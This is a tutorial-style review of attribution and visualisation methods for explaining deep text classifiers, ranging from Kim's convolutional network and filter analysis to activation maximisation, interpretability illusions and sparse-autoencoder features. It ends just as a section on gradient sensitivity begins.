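# Explaining the predictions of deep networks: attribution and visualisation methods for text classifiers and other models

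## Text classifiers and the kinds of explanation given for them

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier may sort film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or news stories by topic. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, programs that turn the text into numbers and pass the numbers through successive layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in this arithmetic until the network correctly classifies most of a large set of labelled examples. Given a new text, the network returns a class and a measure of confidence, but no reasons. Inspecting the weights does little to explain the result, since even a small network has hundreds of thousands of them.

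Explanation methods are meant to give the reasons for a model's predictions. An attribution method gives each feature of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. The full set of scores is called an attribution, and a heatmap shows the scores as colours over the text or image. Visualisation methods show which patterns the units inside a network respond to across many inputs. Researchers developed many of these techniques on image classifiers and then applied them to text, to which some are less suited.

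### Turning words into vectors

Networks compute with numbers, so each word first becomes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used vectors of 300 numbers from word2vec, a shallow network that had learned them from 100 billion words of Google News. The learning needs no labels. As Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, describe it, the procedure hides a word in running text and predicts it from the words on either side. Every word $w$ has one vector $v_w$ for its appearances as a neighbour and another, $v'_w$, for its appearances as the hidden word. If $\bar v$ is the average of the neighbours' vectors, the predicted probability that the hidden word is $w$ is

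$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(\bar v \cdot v'_w)}{\sum_u \exp(\bar v \cdot v'_u)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This way of turning a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1 is the softmax function, and it comes up twice more below. Training raises the probability of the words that really occurred, after which only the neighbour vectors $v_w$ are of further use.

Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. In the word2vec vectors that Kim used, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". When Kim's network was allowed to adjust the vectors during training on a sentiment task, the nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid". The word2vec vectors improved the network's accuracy even without this adjustment. On MR, a standard collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, it reached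 76.1% accuracy with randomly initialised vectors, 81.0% with fixed word2vec vectors and 81.5% with adjusted ones.

### The one-layer convolutional classifier

Kim's network is simple enough to write out in full. The notation follows *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which Zhang and Wallace (2015) ran the same design in many configurations to find out which choices matter.

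The vectors of the $s$ words in a sentence, stacked as rows, form the sentence matrix $\mathbf{A}$, with $s$ rows and one column for each of the $d$ components of a word vector. A filter is a block of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that covers $h$ adjacent rows and the full width of the matrix, so it takes in $h$ whole words at a time. A run of $n$ adjacent words is an n-gram (a bigram if $n$ is 2), and the filter slides down the matrix and gives every n-gram of its size a number. At position $i$ it multiplies each weight by the matrix entry beneath it and adds up the products:

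$$o_i = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{A}[i : i+h-1]$$

There are $s-h+1$ positions. The network adds a constant $b$, the filter's bias, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

$$c_i = \max(0,\; o_i + b)$$

Max pooling then keeps only the highest number that the filter produced anywhere in the text, $p = \max_i c_i$, so each filter yields one number whatever the text's length. Some descriptions put the ReLU after the pooling, which gives the same result because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers.

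With many filters there are many pooled numbers $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and a linear output layer combines them into a score for each class $k$:

$$z_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, p_j + b_k$$

This score, also called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A softmax over the scores of all the classes gives the probabilities. Arras and colleagues start their explanations from the score rather than the probability. This avoids a problem with the probability, which can rise for one class merely because the score of another has fallen.

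Kim used 100 filters for each of three sizes (three, four and five words), which makes 360,000 filter weights and reduces every sentence to 300 pooled numbers. To help explain a prediction, one can look up the n-gram that each pooled number comes from. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that an n-gram has no influence on the decision if it gives no filter its maximum. Word order counts only inside a filter's window. If "not" stands ten words before "good", no filter covers both, and the network can combine them only by adding up their separate evidence at the end.

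### Transformers and attention

One-layer convolutional networks are no longer the best text classifiers. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) report scores of about 78 to 81.5% for them on MR in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a survey whose current version covers methods up to May 2026. BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned on the task, reaches 86.6%, and its descendant DeBERTa reaches 90.0%. The language model GPT-3.5 reaches 92.4% with elaborate prompting and a vote over several runs. The convolutional figures near 81% come from cross-validation, which leaves more data for training than the fixed split used for the other figures, so the real gap is, if anything, wider.

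*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often more accurate, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer language models have since replaced both of the prompted ones, so the accuracy comparison may already be out of date. The convolutional network still has one advantage over all of these models for studying explanations, because a person can follow every step of it by hand.

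In a transformer, attention takes the place of the sliding filter. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a whole network around it in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each word position into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, the network takes the dot product of that word's query with the key of every word in the text (it multiplies the components in pairs and adds the products). It divides each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key, because very large dot products would make training difficult. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the word is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.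 Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such operations, or heads, side by side in each layer, and stacked six layers. A classifier like BERT puts a special marker in front of the text and computes the class scores from the marker's final vector. Any word can affect any other in a single step, and after a few layers the vector at the position of "good" carries information from the whole sentence.

### What an explanation may be

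A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes what the model has learned in general. Someone who wants to know why a filter blocked a particular email needs a local explanation, and an engineer deciding whether to install the filter has more use for a global one. A global explanation can be right on average and still fail for a particular prediction. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a classifier that recognises bicycles mainly by their wheels and handlebars. When something hides those parts in a photograph, this general rule cannot explain why the classifier still predicted "bicycle".

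Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation is the product of an extra computation on a model that is already trained and that nobody designed to explain itself. A built-in explanation comes out of the model's own workings as it makes the prediction. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, sorted 50 papers along both lines:

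| Kind | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Local, post-hoc | A simple model fitted to the classifier's answers on altered copies of one text | 11 |
| Local, built-in | Attention weights | 35 |
| Global, post-hoc | A taxonomy drawn from the vectors that a model has learned for the nodes of a graph | 3 |
| Global, built-in | A set of decision rules | 1 |

Global explanations are scarce in this count partly because the survey was meant to cover work that justifies predictions. The number in the second row is large only if attention weights count as explanations, which is disputed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, reserve the built-in label for models that are interpretable by design. Even for these models, they repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

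Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy, and they can be applied after a system already in use has made a harmful mistake. Madsen and colleagues mention court cases and audits of banks' models as settings that call for this. The objection is that a separate computation may misrepresent the model, and that it may be unreasonable to expect a good explanation of a model that was not designed to be explained. Madsen and colleagues answer that interpretable models are hard to build and tend to suit only one task, so post-hoc methods could do more good, provided that someone checks them. The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts transparency, which is about how a model works, with post-hoc explanation, but notes that some post-hoc analyses try to find out what particular parameters do, which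 is also a question about how the model works.

Large language models can also explain a prediction by writing out their reasoning along with the answer. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, call such methods "prompt-time". They tabulate 24 methods for language models, of which four are prompt-time and 20 are post-hoc.

Attributions are local and mostly post-hoc. Some methods only need to run the model on altered texts, while others need its gradients or all of its weights. The access available can determine the choice of method before quality is considered, because, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, commercial interfaces to large language models typically return a label without comparable class scores.

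One way to evaluate an attribution is a deletion test, in which the experimenter removes features in order of their attribution, highest first, and measures how fast the score or the accuracy falls. Samek and colleagues set out the test for images, and Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) adapted it to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. A steeper fall than under random removal counts as evidence that the attribution found the features the network relied on, though critics object that the damaged inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

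The test measures a heatmap's agreement with the classifier, not with human judgement. Samek and colleagues stress that a heatmap need not match what a person would pick out, or even fall on the object. In an image of a handwritten 3, for example, the blank area on the left is good evidence for a 3, since an 8 would have ink there. A classifier that answers at random will get random heatmaps even if the method that produces them works correctly.

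### Why text is harder than images

A photograph is still a photograph after one pixel is slightly brightened, but text cannot be changed this gradually, because there is no word partway between "good" and "great". The vectors that represent words can be changed gradually. If 0.01 is added to one component of the vector for "good", the network can still process the result, although it no longer corresponds to any word. Any method that relies on slight changes to the input, or on inputs partway between two others, therefore explains the network's behaviour at points that do not correspond to any text. A short distance between vectors also does not guarantee a small change in meaning. In word2vec, for example, the vectors for "good" and "bad" are close together.

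Removing part of an input raises a similar problem. Samek and colleagues replaced square patches of an image with random colours. For text, Arras and colleagues set the word's vector to zero. That vector may not match any word in the vocabulary, though it may have appeared in training as the padding used to lengthen short sentences.

There is also a difference in what the reader wants to see. The inputs to the network are the components of the vectors, so most attribution methods first produce a score for each component, 300 of them for every word in Kim's network. These scores mean little one by one, because the components have no names. Arras and colleagues therefore add them up. If $R_{i,t}$ is the score of component $i$ of the word at position $t$, the word's score is

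$$R(w_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} R_{i,t}$$

A word's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's components. Image heatmaps likewise sum the scores of a pixel's red, green and blue values, but a word has hundreds of components instead of three. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a word whose total is near zero may still have components with large scores of opposite sign.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

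The following toy classifier has the same parts as Kim's network, with two filters in place of 300 and two components per word vector. Its input is the sentence "not good film", with the vectors

- not = (0, 1)
- good = (2, 0)
- film = (0.5, 0)

The first component stands roughly for approval and the second for negation, though the components of real word vectors seldom have such clear meanings. Both filters cover two adjacent words, so each is applied to the sentence's two bigrams, "not good" and "good film".

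Filter A returns the first component of the second word. Filter B returns twice the second component of the first word, plus the first component of the second word, minus 2. In the terms used above, A has the weights (0, 0) for the first word and (1, 0) for the second, with no bias. B has the weights (0, 2) and (1, 0), and a bias of −2. A ReLU and max pooling follow each filter:

| | "not good" | "good film" | After ReLU | After max pooling |
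|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2 | 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | A = 2 |
| Filter B | 2 × 1 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 2 and 0 | B = 2 |

The linear output is the score

$$f = A - 2B = 2 - 2 \times 2 = -2$$

A positive score means a good review. The classifier gives "not good film" a negative score, so it correctly classifies the review as bad. With two classes, a single score $f$ is enough, and the softmax reduces to $1/(1+e^{-f})$, which gives a probability of about 12% that the review is good.

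Filter A measures approval, and filter B corrects for negation. Suppose the second word of a bigram has first component $x$. After "not", filter B returns $2 + x - 2 = x$, and the output subtracts twice this value, so approval of $x$ becomes a score of $-x$. After a word with no negation, filter B returns $x - 2$, which the ReLU turns into zero unless $x$ is greater than 2, the value for "good".

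Deleting a word from this sentence means setting its vector to (0, 0), as Arras and colleagues do. The word then adds nothing to either filter, but the bias of filter B remains. The sentence keeps its three positions and two bigrams. If the gap were closed instead, deleting "good" would put "not" next to "film", creating a bigram that the reviewer never wrote.

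## What the filters of a text classifier respond to

The toy classifier's filters measure approval and negation by design. In a trained network, the weights are learned and have no labels, so researchers have to work out what each filter responds to. They can compare the accuracy of networks with different designs, which gives indirect evidence, or examine the filters of one trained network.

### Evidence from changing the design

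Zhang and Wallace varied the design of the network and measured its accuracy. They called this a sensitivity analysis, and later papers sometimes cite it beside work on attribution, but it does not assign scores to words. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Attention-Gated Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term in the same sense for a network with an added attention layer. In attribution research, sensitivity usually means how fast the network's score changes when a feature of the input changes slightly.

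The study covered nine datasets. Three contain sentences from film reviews (MR and two versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, SST-1 and SST-2). The others contain customer reviews (CR), short opinion phrases (MPQA), subjective and objective sentences (Subj), questions sorted by the type of answer they need (TREC), review sentences sorted by topic (Opi), and Reddit sentences labelled as ironic or not. For the irony dataset, the study measured the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random ironic sentence above a random non-ironic one, so guessing gives 50%.

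The baseline was Kim's design, trained with a cap on the size of the output weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the values entering the output layer. To measure accuracy, Zhang and Wallace split each dataset into ten parts, trained ten networks, tested each on a different part and averaged the results. They repeated this 100 times with the same split, so the average could change only because of randomness in the initial weights, the dropout and the training procedure.

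The average accuracy still varied by up to about 1.5 points, and the AUC on irony ranged from 65.6 to 69.0. On MR, the average accuracy ranged from 80.69% to 81.56%, so a published improvement of half a point on such data may be due to chance. The networks also differ in their weights, so an explanation of one may not hold for another.

For every other design Zhang and Wallace ran ten repeats. The number of words that a filter covers, which they call its region size, made a clear difference. These are the average accuracies with 100 filters of a single size:

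| Words per filter | MR | TREC | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.85 | 85.82 | 80.15 |
| 3 | 80.48 | 91.21 | 81.01 |
| 7 | 81.65 | 90.77 | 82.16 |
| 15 | 81.26 | 90.05 | 82.49 |
| 30 | 80.91 | 89.90 | 83.01 |

A filter that covers one word cannot respond to phrases or word order. On MR, such filters reach 77.85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so single words account for most of the network's accuracy above chance, and phrases add about four points. The average MR sentence has 20 words, so a 30-word filter usually covers the whole sentence, but it is slightly less accurate than a seven-word filter.

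CR is the exception, with accuracy still rising at a filter width of 30 words. Zhang and Wallace suggest that this is because CR's sentences are longer, up to 105 words. That explanation is doubtful, because the average CR sentence has 19 words, about the same as in MR, and the longest sentence in Subj has 120 words, yet Subj does best with filters seven words wide.

Max pooling over the whole text matched or beat every alternative except on SST-1, where taking the maximum within stretches of 30 positions scored 0.02 points higher. Keeping the five highest numbers from each filter instead of only the highest lowered accuracy on MR from 81.25% to 80.83%. Averaging each filter's output over the whole text did much worse, with 83.3% accuracy on TREC compared with about 91.5% for max pooling. Zhang and Wallace tested averaging only on TREC and CR because it was slow and inaccurate.

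Removing the ReLU made little difference. On five of the nine datasets the average was higher without it, but mostly by less than the variation due to chance. Zhang and Wallace take this to suggest that a linear relation between word vectors and labels is sometimes enough. The whole network is still not linear, because max pooling selects a different n-gram in each text.

They suggest that max pooling works well because the position of a telling phrase does not matter, and because some n-grams may predict the class better on their own than the whole sentence does. The accuracy figures fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, since they don't show which n-grams the filters responded to.

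### Deliberate and accidental n-grams

Jacovi and colleagues examined the filters themselves. They trained networks on MR and two much larger datasets, Amazon reviews of electronic products (Elec) and Yelp reviews of businesses. Their networks were smaller than Kim's, with word vectors of 50 numbers and either 10 or 50 filters.

Earlier explanations of such networks listed the n-gram behind each pooled number. This is a problem because max pooling always selects the highest-scoring n-gram, even if a review contains nothing that the filter responds to strongly. Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram deliberate if it was selected because its score was high, and accidental if it was selected only because the rest of the text scored even lower.

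To separate the two, they look for a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter to a class, the one for which its output weight is largest. Then they run the network on many texts and record, for each text, the filter's pooled number $p$ and whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is

$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{number of texts with } p \ge t \text{ and the filter's class predicted}}{\text{number of texts with } p \ge t}$$

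A filter's threshold is the lowest value with a purity of at least 0.75. Purity measures only the correlation between the filter and the network's own predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. A filter's high values may correlate with a class because other filters respond to the same reviews.

They therefore also tested the thresholds by replacing the ReLU with a function that sets every pooled number below its filter's threshold to zero. On MR this removed about 44% of the pooled numbers, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values without harm, so it was essentially useless to the network.

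This is good evidence that many of the n-grams behind the pooled numbers are irrelevant to accuracy, but weaker evidence about any single score. A pooled number below the threshold is still multiplied by its output weight and added to the score, so removing it changes the score even if the predicted class stays the same. The thresholds are therefore better for describing the filters globally than for explaining one prediction exactly.

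Thresholds make local explanations shorter. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly" and offers "good protection". Their small demonstration network has ten filters, six of which count towards the negative class. Max pooling returns an n-gram for every filter, and for one of these six it returned "good protection". A plain list of pooled n-grams would show this phrase as evidence against the product, but the threshold removes such entries.

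### One filter, word by word

The number that a filter gives an n-gram is a sum over its words, so it can be taken apart exactly. A filter covering three words has three blocks of weights, which Jacovi and colleagues call slots. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word and $\mathbf{f}(i)$ the weights of the $i$-th slot, then

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{f}(1) + \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{f}(2) + \mathbf{w}_3 \cdot \mathbf{f}(3)$$

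apart from the bias, which is the same for every n-gram. Each term is a slot activation. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, used the same sums to explain predictions: they trace each pooled number back to its n-gram, divide it among the words in proportion to their slot activations, and multiply by the output weights.

One filter from the Elec network responds to praise. The table gives four of its seven highest-scoring n-grams from real reviews and, in the last row, an n-gram assembled from the highest-scoring word in each slot:

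| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| works - perfect | 1.91 | 0.25 | 3.62 | 5.78 |
| isolation proves invaluable | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| still holding strong | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |
| saves delight invaluable | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |

In the first three rows, most of the score comes from a strong word of praise in the third slot. The score of "still holding strong" comes from moderate values in all three slots. None of the n-grams from the reviews comes close to 9.00, the highest score possible with the network's vocabulary. Across all of this network's filters, the best n-gram in the reviews scored on average 30% less than the best possible one.

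The words with the highest slot activations are often a poor guide to what a filter responds to. In the first slot, "crt" (a type of monitor) scores 2.10, the second-highest value of any word, and in the third slot "england" scores 3.09. Jacovi and colleagues explain that such words rarely appear beside other high-scoring words. Their n-grams therefore rarely get through max pooling, so their inflated values do no damage during training and are not corrected. Describing the filter by n-grams from real reviews instead of its top words avoids including these words. An attacker might be able to mislead the classifier by inserting a few odd phrases that push filters beyond their usual range, but Jacovi and colleagues left testing this for later.

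### Several kinds of phrase in one filter

In principle, training could have avoided this gap by producing filters whose highest-scoring words occur together. Jacovi and colleagues found two reasons why it did not.

A single filter can respond to several families of phrases. Researchers grouped the n-grams above a filter's threshold by their slot activations, using a clustering method that does not need the number of groups in advance. For one filter in the Yelp network, this gave two groups. The larger group, with 83% of the n-grams, contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", in which the activations typically rise from the first slot to the third. The other 17% are phrases such as "go wrong bringing" and "go wrong when", with high activations in the first two slots and little in the third. No n-gram can belong fully to both families, which is one reason none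 reaches the maximum in every slot.

A filter for praise responds to "go wrong" because, in Yelp reviews, these words mostly occur in phrases like "can't go wrong". A heatmap that marked "go wrong" as evidence for a good review would describe this network correctly, even though it would look like a mistake.

The other reason is that some slots serve mainly to rule words out. Jacovi and colleagues looked for such cases by searching for low-scoring n-grams that differ by one word from high-scoring ones. In one Elec filter, "is extremely useful" scores 9.50, of which "extremely" contributes 3.24. Replacing "extremely" with "not", which contributes −3.40, reduces the score to 2.86, although "useful" still contributes 3.96. Similarly, changing "is surprisingly good" to "is not good" reduces the score from 9.42 to 1.70.

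This makes negation hard to trace. Suppose filter A of the toy classifier had the weights (0, −2) for the first word instead of (0, 0). In "not good film", the bigram "not good" would then score −2 + 2 = 0, and "good film" would still score 0.5. Max pooling would return 0.5 from "good film" instead of 2 from "not good". The word "not" would lower the filter's output by 1.5, even though it isn't in the n-gram that produces the output. Jacovi and colleagues therefore mark suppressed phrases separately in their explanations.

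Which words a filter responds to seems to matter more than their order within it, at least when later layers can adapt. In *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data* (2021), Marzban and Crick tested this on 50,000 film reviews with a network of two convolutional layers. They shuffled the weights of the trained first layer, fixed them in place and retrained the rest of the network. Shuffling within each filter lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 81.4%, and shuffling across all the filters lowered it by about five points. With random weights in the first layer, accuracy was only 67.9%.

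Marzban and Crick also ranked the vocabulary by each word's total response, summed over all filters and slots. A new network trained on only the top 5% of words reached 82.5%, about 20 points better than one trained on a random 5%. The ranking is cruder than this result suggests, because a word that excites some filters and suppresses others can total near zero. A random 5% is also an easy baseline to beat, since most words in any vocabulary are rare. The most frequent words would have been a harder baseline.

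### Pictures of units in image networks

Studying what a unit (a single neuron or a whole filter) responds to is an idea that came to text from image networks, where the answer can be shown as a picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced deconvolution, a way of producing such pictures. The network first processes an image as usual, and the program records where the highest value in each max-pooling step came from. The researcher picks one strong activation in a layer and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The program then works backwards. It returns each value to its recorded position, sets negative values to zero, and applies flipped copies of the layer's filters. Repeating these steps down to the first layer produces a pattern of pixels showing which parts of the image caused the activation.

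Zeiler and Fergus applied deconvolution to the nine images that activated each filter most. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. For one filter in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolved patterns showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

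To check the pictures, they moved a grey square across an image and measured the filter's activity at each position. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that the deconvolution had shown. The pictures also revealed faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, and a new design with smaller filters, applied at more closely spaced positions, classified images more accurately.

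Deconvolution needs an image to start from. Activation maximisation instead creates an image for the purpose. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to the classes of a large image classifier. If $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$, they look for the image that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Starting from an all-zero image, the program repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this quantity, and leaves the network's weights alone. The same procedure works for any unit inside the network. Simonyan and colleagues also showed that deconvolution is nearly the same computation as the gradient of the chosen activation with respect to the pixels, and differs only in how it treats ReLUs.

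Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that without constraints such as this penalty, the result is mostly noise, with fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Remedies include blurring the image at each step, shifting it at random, and using a second model that has learned what photographs look like. The second model gives the most realistic pictures, but it is then unclear which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the second model.

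One picture may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. One unit seemed from a single picture to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce several different pictures, they showed that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues concluded from such cases that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

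### From pixels to words

These methods do not carry over directly to text. Both would produce vectors, which cannot be viewed like pixels and may not correspond to any word. Replacing a vector with the nearest real word is unreliable, because the unit may respond to that word much less strongly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) nevertheless describes gradient ascent on the vectors that enter BERT's first layer.

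In a one-layer network, each slot of a filter contributes separately to the sum, so one can find the highest-scoring word for each slot and put the words together. This takes one calculation per word and slot, instead of one for every combination of three words. A phrase built this way, such as "saves delight invaluable", is the text equivalent of a synthesised image and, like one, does not resemble any real input. In a deeper network the words interact, so there is no such shortcut.

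Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, replaced the choice of a word with a noisy softmax over the vocabulary, the Gumbel softmax. Each position in the input starts as a mixture of many words. This mixture can change gradually, and the procedure pushes it towards a single word. The resulting texts activated the chosen neurons more strongly than any the researchers found in a large collection of similar text.

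Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, worked with real words throughout. Their method changes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise the activation, and the program tries out a sample of the promising ones. To keep the text readable, the quantity to maximise is

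$$f(t) - \lambda\, H(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the unit's activation on text $t$ and $H(t)$ measures how improbable the language model finds the text on average per token. The program works with several values of $\lambda$ at once. The results range from fluent texts with moderate activation to gibberish with very high activation, so the researcher can see how much fluency each gain in activation costs.

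### Misleading pictures and examples

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that pictures made by activation maximisation can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They modified an image network by adding a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during activation maximisation. The altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but it responded to artificial images as a doughnut unit would, so activation maximisation produced a picture of a doughnut. Adding such circuits to every unit of the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

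In another network they did without the detector and relied on synthesised images usually producing much higher activations than photographs. They added units that stay at zero for all photographs and respond only to activations above the range that photographs produce. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked almost the same, and accuracy did not change. The method exploits a gap between photographs and synthesised images, similar to the gap between natural and possible n-grams in text filters.

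Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter mainly to an auditor examining another company's model. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network. If a synthesised picture for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from synthesised pictures were hardly more similar to those from photographs of the same class than to those from photographs of other classes. The similarity to photographs of the same class increased only in the last third. The test covered only pictures synthesised for units in the last layer, and a picture could capture the right object even if it differed from photographs in fine detail.

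They support these findings with a proof about what can be learned from a unit's maximum. Suppose one knows only the inputs at which a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and the two values. For a general neural network, the best guaranteed prediction for any other input is then the midpoint between the values, which can be calculated without a picture. This holds even if the activation is known never to fall as the inputs increase. For example, two functions can both rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, one almost entirely near the start and the other almost entirely near the end. They have the same highest and lowest points, but at $x = 0.5$ one is close to 1 and the other close to 0.

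The proof rules out a guarantee that the pictures are reliable, but it doesn't establish how often they mislead in practice. Researchers also usually know more about a unit than its two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining them with real examples.

Real examples can mislead too, because a neuron's top examples from a single collection of texts can suggest a clear but wrong idea of what it responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer, measured at the marker in front of the text. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels,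 they were about characters taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons, looked meaningful about as often as single neurons, in 82% of cases.

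Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the top sentences come from a different region each time. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common, whatever the direction represents. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per set.

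The neurons did carry some meaning, however. In any one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. Such consistent directions exist, but ten top sentences are a poor way to find them. Similarly, a description of a text classifier's filter applies to the kind of text it came from. A filter that responds to "go wrong" as praise in restaurant reviews could respond incorrectly to the phrase in repair manuals.

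### Features in large language models

If single neurons mix several meanings, other directions in the vector space may be easier to interpret. A common view is that a language model represents far more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, write it as follows for a vector $x$ taken from inside the model:

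$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first matrix expands $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and the second approximately rebuilds $x$ from them. During training, a penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given input, so the autoencoder has to represent each vector with a few active latents. Studies have found that latents tend to correspond to single features more often than neurons do. The autoencoder provides only the directions, so researchers still have to find out what each latent responds to, using the same methods as for neurons and filters.

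The standard method is to run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages that activate a latent most. One pass through the collection covers thousands of latents, so the method is efficient for surveys. However, the passages depend on the collection, a weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues exposed. Cardoso and colleagues add that features that happen to occur together in the collection, such as a topic and the language of the text, are hard to tell apart.

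The alternative is to construct a text that activates the latent. In 2025, Graham and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, to compare ways of doing this. One of their methods keeps the tokens that activate the latent most and uses a second language model to rewrite the words around them to make the text more natural.

Cardoso and colleagues, working with latents from the same model, found that replacing tokens one at a time often gets stuck and that the result depends heavily on the starting text. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several groups of short texts by adding and inserting likely tokens. It then improves them by replacing tokens, using either the gradient or the language model's predictions to choose candidates. The groups do not compete with one another at first, so if a latent responds to several kinds of text,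 ADAPT is more likely to find more than one. ADAPT outperformed three earlier methods across layers and types of latent.

A high activation does not establish what the latent does in ordinary text, because a constructed prompt may be as far from normal use as "saves delight invaluable". Cardoso and colleagues therefore compare their prompts' activations with those the latent reaches in real text. Each run covers one latent and takes about 80 seconds on a single graphics processor, so searching a collection still takes less computing time when surveying thousands of latents. Constructed prompts are more practical for a few latents of particular interest, or for combinations of latents that are too rare to find in a collection.

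## Sensitivity: what the gradient says about a word

Descriptions of filters and latents cover many texts, but explaining one prediction means scoring the words of a single text. The simplest score is sensitivity, which is how fast the class score changes when a word's vector changes very slightly.

### The gradient of a word

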